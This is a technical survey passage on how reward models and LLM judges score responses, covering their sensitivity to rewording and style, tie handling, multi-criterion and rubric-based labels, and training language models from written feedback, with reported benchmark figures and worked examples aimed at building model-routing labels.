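Changing the question can also reveal what a score depends on. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, studied reward models that grade maths solutions, mostly process reward models. They sampled 32 solutions to each question, then removed or altered part of the text and recorded how much the score changed.

Removing the question generally had little effect on the scores. Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed them much more, especially on GSM8K's school maths problems. Cutting the second half of a solution often changed the score more than cutting the first half, and leaving only the final answer changed it most.

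"Consistency" in the title refers to a solution's internal coherence and its fit with the question, not to whether two responses mean the same thing.

Xu and colleagues then used the altered inputs to choose the best of several solutions. The table gives average accuracy on four maths benchmarks for two language models, each paired with a different reward model:

| Text given to the reward model | Qwen 7B, best of 16 | Llama 1B, best of 8 |
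|---|---|---|
| None (a single solution, no selection) | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Full solution only | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 64.6% | 32.6% |
| A different question and the full solution | 65.4% | 24.0% |

Even without the question, selecting outputs by reward-model score kept about 80% of its benefit for Qwen and 70% for Llama. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess coherence and don't really understand the problem.

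The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. A solution usually repeats the figures it needs, so a reader can check that 12 − 4 + 1 = 9 without seeing the question about Jane's apples. When the numbers in a question change, the old solution is wrong, so its score should change a lot. The mismatched questions also removed the benefit of selection for Llama, which could not happen if the reward model ignored the question.

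A coherent solution to a misread question is more worrying. For example, someone might divide Jane's 9 apples between her two siblings and correctly get 4.5 each. A reader can find the mistake only by checking the solution against the question. A reward model that relies mainly on coherence could score this solution almost as highly as the right one.

The sensitivity to missing steps also affects labels. Suppose both models conclude that each person gets 3 apples, but the large model shows its working and the small model gives only the result. Their scores may be far apart even though their final answers match. That gap is appropriate for a student who wants an explanation, but the label "large" wastes money if a program reads only the final number.

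### Many correct answers

Scores can also differ arbitrarily between answers that are equally good but say different things. RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, tests for this in its Ties subset. The subset has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where red and green are equally good.

The test has two parts. First, every correct answer must score higher than every wrong one. Second, the margin between correct and wrong answers must be larger than the spread between the highest and lowest correct answers:

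lowest correct score − highest wrong score > highest correct score − lowest correct score

Suppose the seven correct colours score between 1.0 and 3.0, and the best wrong answer scores 0.5. The reward model passes the first part but fails the second, because the margin (0.5) is smaller than the spread (2.0). If the correct colours scored between 2.6 and 3.0, the margin would be 2.1 and the spread 0.4, and the model would pass both parts. The second part compares two gaps from the same prompt, so shifting or rescaling all the scores doesn't change the result.

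The subset's score combines the two parts. These are the 2025 results for some of the leading systems:

| System | Ties | Average of all six subsets |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, 70 billion parameters (LLM judge) | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| Databricks PGRM | 88.9 | 80.0 |
| Malik and colleagues' own reward model, 70 billion parameters | 88.3 | 76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 (LLM judge) | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 81.8 | 75.3 |
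| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters (Llama) | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4 billion parameters (Qwen) | 67.4 | 75.5 |

The system with the best average was well behind on ties, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to this ability. In a 2026 comparison by Huang and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model scored 73.5% on the same subset, so the problem remains in more recent work.

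Training data can make a large difference to a reward model's Ties score. When Malik and colleagues built reward models from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on one preference dataset gave a score of 62.4, another gave 56.0, and both gave 87.6. They don't explain the jump, and other base models gained much less from combining the datasets.

When Malik and colleagues had LLM judges rate responses from 1 to 10, the judges often gave several responses the same score. This may be an advantage over reward models, because a coarse scale can hide small, arbitrary preferences. Engineers could get a similar effect from a reward model by treating small score gaps as ties. In routing, this would also avoid paying for the large model when its answer scores only slightly higher.

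### Training for stable scores

A direct remedy is to penalise a reward model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. Wu and colleagues trained on responses with human ratings and used the loss

loss = (score − target)² + α × (score − score of the paraphrase)²

with α = 10. If the target is 3.0, the response scores 2.8 and its paraphrase 2.5, the loss is 0.04 + 10 × 0.09 = 0.94, and almost all of it comes from the disagreement between the two versions. The first term is still essential, because a reward model that gave every response the same score would have no penalty at all.

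| Subject | Standard training, original → altered | With the penalty, original → altered |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard (subtle differences) | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty lowered accuracy on the original pairs by 1.7 to 5.7 points. On the altered pairs, accuracy rose by 3.2 to 4.3 points in Chat, Chat Hard and Reasoning, and the gain exceeded the loss in all but Chat Hard. In Safety, accuracy fell on both kinds of pair. Wu and colleagues regard the altered pairs as the better guide to real use, because reward models may have overfitted to RewardBench. Their view is plausible for swapped answer formats, but less so for look-alike letters or misleading comments.

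Although the penalty used only paraphrases, it helped more with other kinds of edit. The drop caused by paraphrasing shrank only from 6.6 to 6.4 points on Chat Hard, and it grew from 4.9 to 5.5 points on reasoning. Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples, with the same target scores as the originals, helped less than the penalty.

Wu and colleagues also had each reward model pick the best of 64 responses. Llama-3-70B preferred the choices of the model trained with the penalty in up to 59% of comparisons. But Llama-3-70B had also written the training paraphrases, so a test with human judges would be more convincing.

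Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, present another method, Crome, which adds two kinds of pair to the training data. For the first kind, they use a language model to improve or damage one aspect of an answer, such as its factual accuracy, and label the better version as preferred. For the second, they attach two existing answers to an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. Neither answer is useful for that question, so differences in length or style should not affect their scores.

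For a tie, the loss is the usual cross-entropy with a soft label of 0.5. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. In Razin and colleagues' DPO experiment, ties did harm because each pair had to be labeled with a winner, which the 0.5 label avoids.

Crome raised average accuracy on the original RewardBench from 79.1% to 85.5% for a Bradley–Terry reward model built on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Most of the gain came from safety, where accuracy rose from 69.3% to 84.1%, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell by one point. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the extra pairs, so some of the gain might come from a stronger model's examples rather than from Crome's method. However, the gains largely remained when the much smaller Gemma 3 27B wrote the pairs.

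The evidence that Crome makes scores more stable is weaker. Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt reWordBench, which Wu and colleagues had not released, and tested versions of their models that read both responses together. Crome did better than the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of edit. But its accuracy fell by 20% relative to the original pairs, compared with 22% for an earlier method, RRM, so its lead on the altered pairs came mainly from its higher accuracy on the original ones.

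Srivastava and colleagues also tried labelling an answer and its paraphrase as a tie, which is close to Wu and colleagues' approach. This helped, but other kinds of tie helped more. They say paraphrase ties helped less because paraphrasing can accidentally change the content, and because paraphrases don't vary in the ways that real answers do. On the altered pairs, the best results came from rewriting the worse answer to match the content of the better one while keeping the worse answer's style.

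### How far one response's score can move

Accuracy on a benchmark doesn't measure how much an answer's score changes when the same content is presented differently. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, measured this for LLM judges, using 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people. They made 55 versions of each plan by reordering sections, changing the formatting or rephrasing the text. To rephrase a plan, a language model worked from a structured record of its facts, such as times and prices, which controls the meaning better than free paraphrasing.

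Three judges scored every version, with the temperature set to zero to minimise randomness. For medium- and high-quality plans, the standard deviation across versions was about 0.8 points for groups of two and 1.0 for groups of eight. Changing only the order in which a plan discussed three travellers changed Gemini 3 Flash's score for one plan from 3.5 to 5.5. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave five orderings of the same plan scores between 3.5 and 8.3, though its scores also varied when it scored identical text again.

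Gemini gave identical text the same score every time, but its scores still varied across reworded versions of the same answer. A reward model should behave the same way, since it computes its score in one pass without drawing random tokens. Engineers therefore need to reword a response and score it again to detect this problem, because scoring the same text twice won't reveal it.

The exact figures may not carry over from LLM judges to reward models. Group travel plans are also hard to score, because the judge has to decide how much each traveller's wishes count. When Zheng and colleagues had Gemini score fixed criteria with fixed weights, the variance fell by about half for groups of eight, from 1.57 to 0.82, but rose from 0.45 to 0.70 for groups of two.

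### Which labels flip

In the earlier example, the large model's response scores 2.6 and the small model's scores 2.1, so the gap is 0.5 and the label is "large". If a rewording lowers the first score by 0.4 and raises the second by 0.2, the gap becomes −0.1 and the label changes to "small". The same shifts would reduce a gap of 2.2 to 1.6 and leave the label unchanged.

More generally, suppose that rewording moves each score independently along a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Then

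P(label flips) = Φ(−gap / (σ × √2))

where the gap is the average over all wordings, and Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. With σ = 0.3:

| True score gap | Chance that the label is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1.0 | 1% |
| 2.2 | about 1 in 10 million |

Only the ratio of the gap to σ matters, so a gap of 0.5 may be reliable with one reward model and close to meaningless with another. Engineers can estimate σ by paraphrasing a few hundred responses and measuring how much the scores change, as long as someone checks that the paraphrases keep the original meaning.

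Zheng and colleagues derive a similar formula for reinforcement learning that compares each response with the average of its group. In a group of eight, if the noise from rewording has the same standard deviation as the real differences in quality, a response whose real quality is one standard deviation above average has an 86% chance of scoring above average. If the noise is twice as large, the chance falls to 70%.

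Hard labels are the least reliable when the score gap is close to the cutoff. If the label is the sign of the gap, the cutoff is zero, so a gap of 0.1 is fragile. With a margin of 1, a gap of 1.1 is just as fragile. Soft labels are affected less. In the example above, the soft label moves from 0.62 to 0.48, which still describes the pair as close.

When a router or a language model learns from thousands of labels, random effects of wording partly cancel out. Discarding pairs with small score gaps removes many of the remaining errors. Neither averaging nor filtering helps when the reward model gives a bonus to one model's usual style. If the longer of two equally good answers got a bonus of 0.6, the pair would pass a filter that requires a gap of at least 0.5, and the label would favour the longer answer every time. When two models usually write answers of very different length or format,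 labels comparing them are therefore unsafe to use, even at moderate gaps, until engineers have checked how much of the gap disappears when both answers have the same style.

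## Labels that keep more of the text

Engineers can keep more information than a single score holds by comparing two responses directly, grading several qualities separately, or keeping a written critique. All of these usually cost more than scoring with a reward model, so they are worthwhile only if the extra information improves the trained system enough to justify the expense.

### Measuring agreement

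An agreement measure takes both responses as input, often with the prompt, and returns a number for how well they match. Examples include ConsRoute's reranker and entailment models, which are classifiers that predict whether one text entails another, meaning that anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Two texts mean the same thing if each entails the other.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot about returning a pair of shoes:

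- Answer A: "You can return them within 30 days."
- Answer B: "We accept returns on these shoes for 30 days."
- Answer C: "You can return them within 30 days if you have the receipt."

A and B entail each other. A also entails C, because a customer who can return the shoes unconditionally can return them with a receipt. But C doesn't entail A, since the shop may turn away a customer who has lost the receipt. A one-way check could therefore treat A and C as equivalent, but a two-way check would not.

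The classifier gives a probability for each direction, and engineers have to combine the two to get a single label. If it gives 0.95 for "A entails C" and 0.10 for "C entails A", the average is 0.53 and the lower value is 0.10. The lower value is the better label because equivalence requires both directions to hold. Storing both numbers keeps more information, since the direction of the difference can matter. An engineer might accept the small model writing C where the large model wrote A, because C is only more cautious. The same engineer might reject the reverse, because the small model's output would then promise the customer more than the large model's.

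Two-way entailment is often too strict for long answers, because one harmless extra sentence is enough to make the test fail. An LLM judge is more flexible, because engineers can instruct it to ignore greetings and background details but count a missing condition, such as the receipt, as a difference in meaning. However, the judge is usually a larger model, and its label can depend on the wording of the instructions.

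Checking entailment takes only two passes per prompt for a routing dataset with one response from each of two models. The number of passes grows quickly with more responses, as it does for any model that reads responses in pairs, and ten responses need 90 passes.

The systems of Soiffer and colleagues (2025) and Pishehvar and colleagues (2026) check agreement while they are answering users, and call a large model when answers from one or more small models disagree. The extra answers limit how much such a system can save. If a small model's answer costs 1 unit and a large model's costs 12, drawing five small answers and escalating a share e of prompts costs

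cost per prompt = 5 + 12e

This is cheaper than always using the large model only if the system escalates fewer than 58% of prompts. If the small model generates ten answers per prompt, the limit falls to 17%.

Agreement measures also produce a single number, but they use both texts to compute it, so they can distinguish a reworded curry recipe from an omelette recipe. Like ConsRoute's labels, they don't show which of two different answers is better.

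### Separate scores for separate qualities

ArmoRM, the reward model that labelled the data for BEST-Route, rates each response on several objectives, such as helpfulness and correctness. It then merges the ratings with learned weights that depend on the prompt:

score = weight₁ × rating₁ + weight₂ × rating₂ + …

Suppose a response gets 0.8 for accuracy and 0.3 for brevity. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, its score is 0.75, and with equal weights it is 0.55. An engineer who stores the two ratings can calculate both scores. The company that starts selling to hospitals and wants to count accuracy double can therefore recalculate its scores from the stored ratings, as long as accuracy was one of the original objectives.

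ArmoRM's separate ratings haven't made it especially accurate. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it averaged 63.4 across four benchmarks that test agreement with known preferences, while two single-score Skywork models of the same size averaged 67.1 and 84.3. The three models had different training data, so the comparison doesn't show that separate ratings reduce accuracy. The difference between the two Skywork models suggests that training matters more than the number of ratings.

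Engineers can use the same idea for routing labels. Garg, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026), in *HyDRA*, built a router for the coding assistant GitHub Copilot that learns four labels per request. To make them, the cheap GPT-5.4-mini and the stronger GPT-5.3-Codex answer the same request. An LLM judge reads both answers and grades each from 1 to 5 on reasoning, code generation, debugging and tool use. It does this twice with the answers in opposite orders, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first. For each skill, the label is

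requirement = max(0, strong model's grade − cheap model's grade) / 5

If the debugging grades are 4.5 and 2.5, the debugging requirement is 0.4. If both models get a 4 for code generation, that requirement is 0.

A BERT-style network with 149 million parameters learns to predict the four requirements from the user's message. Each language model in the pool has a capability profile, which Garg and colleagues calculate from public benchmarks and rescale to match the router's predictions. The router then computes

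shortfall = sum over skills of weight × max(0, requirement − capability)

and picks the cheapest model whose shortfall is below a set limit. Suppose a request needs 0.4 in debugging and 0.1 in reasoning, and a model offers 0.2 and 0.5. With weights of 1, the shortfall is 0.2, because the model's spare reasoning ability can't make up for weak debugging. A router that averaged the two skills would compare a need of 0.25 with a capability of 0.35 and wrongly conclude that the model was good enough.

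Engineers can add a new language model by writing a profile for it, without retraining the router. But as with ordinary score gaps, a pair of excellent answers gets the same label as a pair of useless ones. Here, a pair also gets that label when the cheap model's answer beats the strong model's on every skill.

HyDRA solved 74.0% of the 500 real software problems in SWE-Bench Verified, at 54.1% less than the cost of always using Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved 74.2%. Copilot's previous router, which learned a single strong-or-weak label, solved 73.8% and saved only 9.1%. However, the old router could choose between only two models, while HyDRA had five. One of them, GPT-5.3-Codex, solved 73.4% by itself and saved 57.3%, so most of HyDRA's saving was available without any router.

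A comparison with RouteLLM is fairer, because both routers chose between the same two models. HyDRA solved 72.8% of the problems and saved 20.2%. At a similar setting, RouteLLM solved 72.0%, or four fewer problems, and saved 18.6%. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that merging the skills into one number does little harm on SWE-Bench, where almost every problem needs a similar mix of reasoning and coding. They expect separate labels to help more when requests and models are more varied, which is plausible, but these results don't test it.

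The separate labels did help reveal an error. Annotators rated about 3,800 requests on the same four skills, and Garg and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance agreement. The router's agreement with the human ratings was 0.53 for debugging but −0.04 for tool use, the skill with the largest weight in the routing formula. The overall figure of 0.40 would not have shown this. The annotators' agreement with one another was 0.64. An LLM judge's agreement with the human ratings was 0.24, lower than the router's overall figure, so separate labels can still be unreliable if the judge is.

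### Comparing responses criterion by criterion

OpenRS, the system that Jia and colleagues built, reads two responses together and also stores several judgements about them. It uses an ordinary LLM as the judge and works in four steps:

1. The judge lists the important differences between the responses.
2. It writes criteria that address those differences and gives each a weight, following a general guide that Jia and colleagues call a meta-rubric.
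3. It compares the responses on each criterion, from −2 (the first is much worse) to 2 (the first is much better).
4. A program combines the verdicts:

preference = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of weights

For the shoe answers, suppose the shop does require a receipt. Compared with A, C might get 2 for accuracy (weight 3) and −1 for brevity (weight 1). The preference for C over A is then the weighted average, (3 × 2 − 1 × 1) / 4 = 1.25. An engineer can read the criteria and verdicts behind this number, and can recalculate it without brevity if brevity shouldn't count.

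OpenRS judges each pair in both orders and records a tie if the results conflict. It uses separate automatic checks for requirements such as a word limit. No one trains the judge, but its general guide was tuned to match human preferences on about 2,000 labelled pairs. Another language model proposed edits to the guide, and a search kept the versions that agreed best with those preferences.

With a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, OpenRS averaged 89.4 on the four benchmarks, compared with 84.3 for the best single-score model, which has 8 billion parameters. A comparison in which both systems use the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model removes the difference in size:

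| Benchmark | OpenRS | Skywork-Reward-V2 (single score) |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 75.1 | 78.2 |
| PPE Preference (Chinese) | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| RM-Bench | 92.4 | 82.6 |
| JudgeBench | 89.5 | 73.4 |

OpenRS has a higher average than the single-score reward model, but the reward model scores higher on two of the four benchmarks. OpenRS did best on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices subtle errors and ignores style, and JudgeBench, which uses difficult reasoning problems. It was weakest on precise instructions. It also has to generate differences, criteria and verdicts twice for every pair, while the reward model generates no text.

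The larger version's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 90.7% to 88.9% when the judge skipped the list of differences. It fell to 86.2% when the judge wrote the criteria before seeing the responses, and to 86.1% when it graded each response separately. Much of the benefit therefore came from reading the two responses together and choosing criteria to fit them.

Jia and colleagues also used OpenRS to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. Comparing every pair of responses would take a lot of computation, so OpenRS compares each response with one chosen at random from the same group. The trained model averaged 71.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 68.4 for a model trained with a scalar reward model, which outputs a single score. A model trained with the same judge grading each response separately averaged 69.4. Almost three quarters of the improvement over the scalar-trained model came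 from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, where OpenRS training scored 54.4 and scalar training 43.8. On EQ-Bench, the scalar-trained model did better, with 82.2 to 81.2.

### When rubrics make judging worse

A rubric, or list of grading criteria, can also make a judge less accurate. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model pick the best responses in RewardBench 2. The model was right 57.0% of the time without a rubric and 50.6% of the time when it first wrote a rubric for each prompt.

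The model wrote these rubrics without seeing the responses, much like the weaker version of OpenRS. When Yue and colleagues had another language model classify a sample of the failures, it attributed 34.2% to missing criteria and 24.1% to criteria that were rigid or didn't fit the task. For the question about shoes, a rubric with a missing criterion might ask only for a clear, polite answer that states the time limit. A and C would both pass because the rubric doesn't mention the receipt, the only important difference between them.

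The effect also depends on the subject. When the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the rubrics, the Qwen judge's accuracy rose from 30.0% to 41.1% on precise instructions but fell from 69.6% to 53.4% on safety. Its average stayed at 57.0%, so the average alone doesn't show that the rubrics had any effect. A checklist suits a prompt that asks for exactly three paragraphs, but a checklist based on a harmful request may reward a response for complying.

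Yue and colleagues got better results by writing one guide per subject and reusing it for every prompt, instead of writing a new rubric each time. Each guide contains a list of principles and a procedure for comparing responses. They selected each guide using 100 labelled cases, and the Qwen judge's accuracy rose to 70.5%. The labelled cases came from the same benchmark as the test, so some of the gain may come from learning that benchmark's conventions.

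### Reward models that write out their reasoning

Some reward models write out their reasoning before they give a score or choose a response. This takes more compute than a single pass, but the model can work through a calculation or check a claim before deciding. A person can also read the reasoning afterwards. But training pipelines usually keep only the final verdict, so the label contains no more information than an ordinary one, though it may be right more often.

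The evidence for that is mixed. Two 32-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1, which reasons in this way, scored 79.1 and 83.9 on RM-Bench in Jia and colleagues' comparison. The older single-score models scored between 68 and 74, but the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 reached 92.8 without writing out any reasoning. On RewardBench 2, Yue and colleagues measured 47.3% and 43.1% for two smaller versions of RM-R1, both below the 57.0% of the ordinary Qwen judge. These systems use different base models and training data, so the results don't isolate the effect of reasoning, but they do show that a single-score model can beat a larger one that reasons.

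### Rubrics for training a router

The routers described so far choose one model for a whole answer. *Rubric-Guided Process Reward for Stepwise Model Routing* (Ye, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents RoRo, a system that can switch between models at every step. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters drafts a step, and the router either keeps the draft or has a 14-billion-parameter model rewrite it.

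A reward based only on the final answer doesn't reveal which of these decisions were useful. RoRo therefore adds a rubric during training:

1. One model reads several attempts at the same problem and writes criteria for good routing, such as calling the large model before an error spreads.
2. A statistical filter removes criteria that don't help to predict which attempts are better once correctness and cost are taken into account.
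3. A second model scores each attempt using the remaining criteria.
4. The router learns from the combined reward:

reward = correctness − λ × tokens written by the large model + β × rubric score

Ye and colleagues trained the second model with a Bradley–Terry loss, so it still reduces the rubric's criteria to one number. The baseline without the rubric learns only from correctness and cost.

On five sets of maths and science problems, RoRo averaged 61.0% accuracy with 20% of the compute needed to use the large model throughout, compared with 59.5% for the best earlier router. With 60% of the compute, it reached 70.0%, compared with 68.6%. Removing the rubric score lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on MATH-500 and by 3.4 on OmniMath, another set of maths problems. A fixed, handwritten rubric recovered part of this loss but still left accuracy 1.5 points below the full system on both.

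These gains are modest but credible, because the tests check final answers and don't reuse the rubric's scores. The extra work happens only during training. The finished router is a tiny network that runs without the rubric or the two models that write and apply it.

### Training on written feedback

A critique such as "You forgot to count Jane" gives the reason for a judgment, which a score leaves out. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* that a correct but repetitive response and a concise one full of typos might both score 0.8. A model trained on these scores can't tell which problem to fix.

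The usual scalar baseline in this research is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples several responses to a prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. Training then makes every token in an above-average response more likely and every token in a below-average response less likely.

#### Using feedback as part of the prompt

Luo and colleagues train what they call a feedback-conditional policy:

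1. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answers a set of problems, and GPT-5-nano writes feedback on one correct and one incorrect answer to each.
2. The Qwen model learns to produce each answer from the problem and the feedback that the answer received.
3. To get a good answer, a user puts positive feedback before the problem, as if the answer had already earned it.
4. In a second stage, the model writes new answers in this way, GPT-5-nano writes new feedback on them, and training continues with that feedback.

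In theory, the trained model gives each answer the probability

new probability = original probability × chance that the answer receives this feedback / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 30% of the original model's answers are correct, and GPT-5-nano calls 80% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones "accurate and clear". Asking for an answer that deserves this feedback would raise the share of correct answers to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.035) = 87%.

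The measured gains were much smaller. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage. The scalar baseline for this stage, which trains on the correct answers, reached 30.4%. After the second stage, the feedback method and GRPO scored nearly the same, at 38.7% and 38.4%.

The model learned to use the feedback. On MATH-500, it was right 68.5% of the time with positive feedback in the prompt and 17.1% of the time with negative feedback. But praise for concise answers made its answers shorter and shorter, and training became unstable until Luo and colleagues removed comments about length. The method also still depends on scores, because GPT-5-nano's scores determined which comments counted as positive.

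#### Finding the mistake within a response

A program's error message can help to locate a mistake. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use such messages in a method called SDPO:

1. The model answers a question.
2. The system collects feedback, such as an error message or a correct answer from another attempt.
3. The same model reads the question with this feedback and recalculates the probability of each token in its original answer.
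4. Training moves the model's original probabilities towards the recalculated ones.

For each possible token, the training signal is

signal = ln(probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

In one example, a user asks for code that lists the numbers up to n, then says not to include n. Suppose the code that adds 1 to the upper limit had a probability of 0.8, and the feedback lowers it to 0.2. That code gets a signal of ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, while the correct parts get signals near zero. GRPO would give the same signal to every token in the answer.

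On 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. SDPO also matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. SDPO needs an extra pass to recalculate the probabilities, but this is much faster than generating another answer.

Not all of this advantage came from written feedback. In a shorter test on the same problems, SDPO scored 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with the model's own correct solutions alone, and 48.3% with both. The system finds those solutions by checking which attempts pass the tests, which is the same information GRPO gets as a reward. SDPO also did better than GRPO on average on science questions and tool use when it learned only from correct attempts, scoring about 70% compared with 67%.

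GRPO still scored higher in some of these comparisons. After five hours of training on biology questions, it scored 59.9% against 56.8% with a Qwen model and 55.8% against 52.8% with an Olmo model. It also did better on the programming problems with a Qwen model of only 1.5 billion parameters. A small model may not be able to use the feedback well enough to correct itself.

#### Learning from a revised answer

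Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, let the model revise its work during training:

1. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters answers a question.
2. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model writes a critique.
3. The Llama model reads the critique and writes a second answer.
4. Training adjusts how likely the Llama model is to write that second answer when it sees only the original question.

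The adjustment is proportional to

weight = reward of the second answer − average reward of the first answers

If one of four first answers was right, a correct revision gets a weight of 0.75 and an incorrect one gets −0.25. In a second method, the Llama model also learns to predict the critique itself, alongside its usual reinforcement learning. Neither method needs a critique once training is over. The table gives accuracy on first answers:

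| Test | GRPO | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 5.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

The gains are very large on puzzles and small on maths. AIME has only 30 problems, so a three-point improvement is about one problem. A version of GRPO that also trained the model to revise reached 95.0% on a third puzzle, Binary Matrix, close to the two new methods' 97.6% and 97.8%.

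Song and colleagues also replaced the critiques with a sentence stating only whether the first answer was correct. Learning from revisions then worked much less well, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the critic was far larger than the model it was teaching, and some of the gain may come from the critic's greater knowledge.

#### Tasks without a correct answer

Written feedback might be most useful where quality is hard to measure. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model called DITTO to imitate people, for example by negotiating or making the mistakes a student would make. DITTO writes a draft, receives a critique and writes a revision. GRPO then compares the scores of all the drafts and revisions for the same prompt.

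DITTO averaged 0.726 on ten tasks, compared with 0.678 for ordinary GRPO. One of the largest gains, from 0.47 to 0.61, was in choosing the reply that matched a person's writing style. GRPO scored higher on two tasks, role-playing characters from books and imitating students' mistakes, by 0.03 and 0.02. Sun and colleagues used only 100 examples per task, so differences this small could be due to chance.

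They also tried versions of SDPO on Sotopia, a test of social skills, but the results collapsed on most measures. Adding GRPO's scalar reward improved the results, although DITTO still did better. A method that learns well from error messages may therefore not work with subjective criticism.

### The final ordering

All four of these training methods still use scores or pass-or-fail results to select positive comments, identify correct attempts or weight revisions. In principle, a language model can learn from a critique without either, but a router needs an ordering because it has to send each prompt to one model. If one answer is correct but wordy and the other is brief but leaves out the receipt, someone has to decide which fault matters more before the pair can become a routing label.

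Agreement measures use a threshold to make this decision, and ArmoRM, HyDRA and OpenRS use a set of weights. Engineers need to store the separate judgements, not just the final number, to change the threshold or weights later without collecting new responses. The stored judgements also let them find out which judgement caused a bad choice, as the human ratings made possible for HyDRA's tool-use labels.
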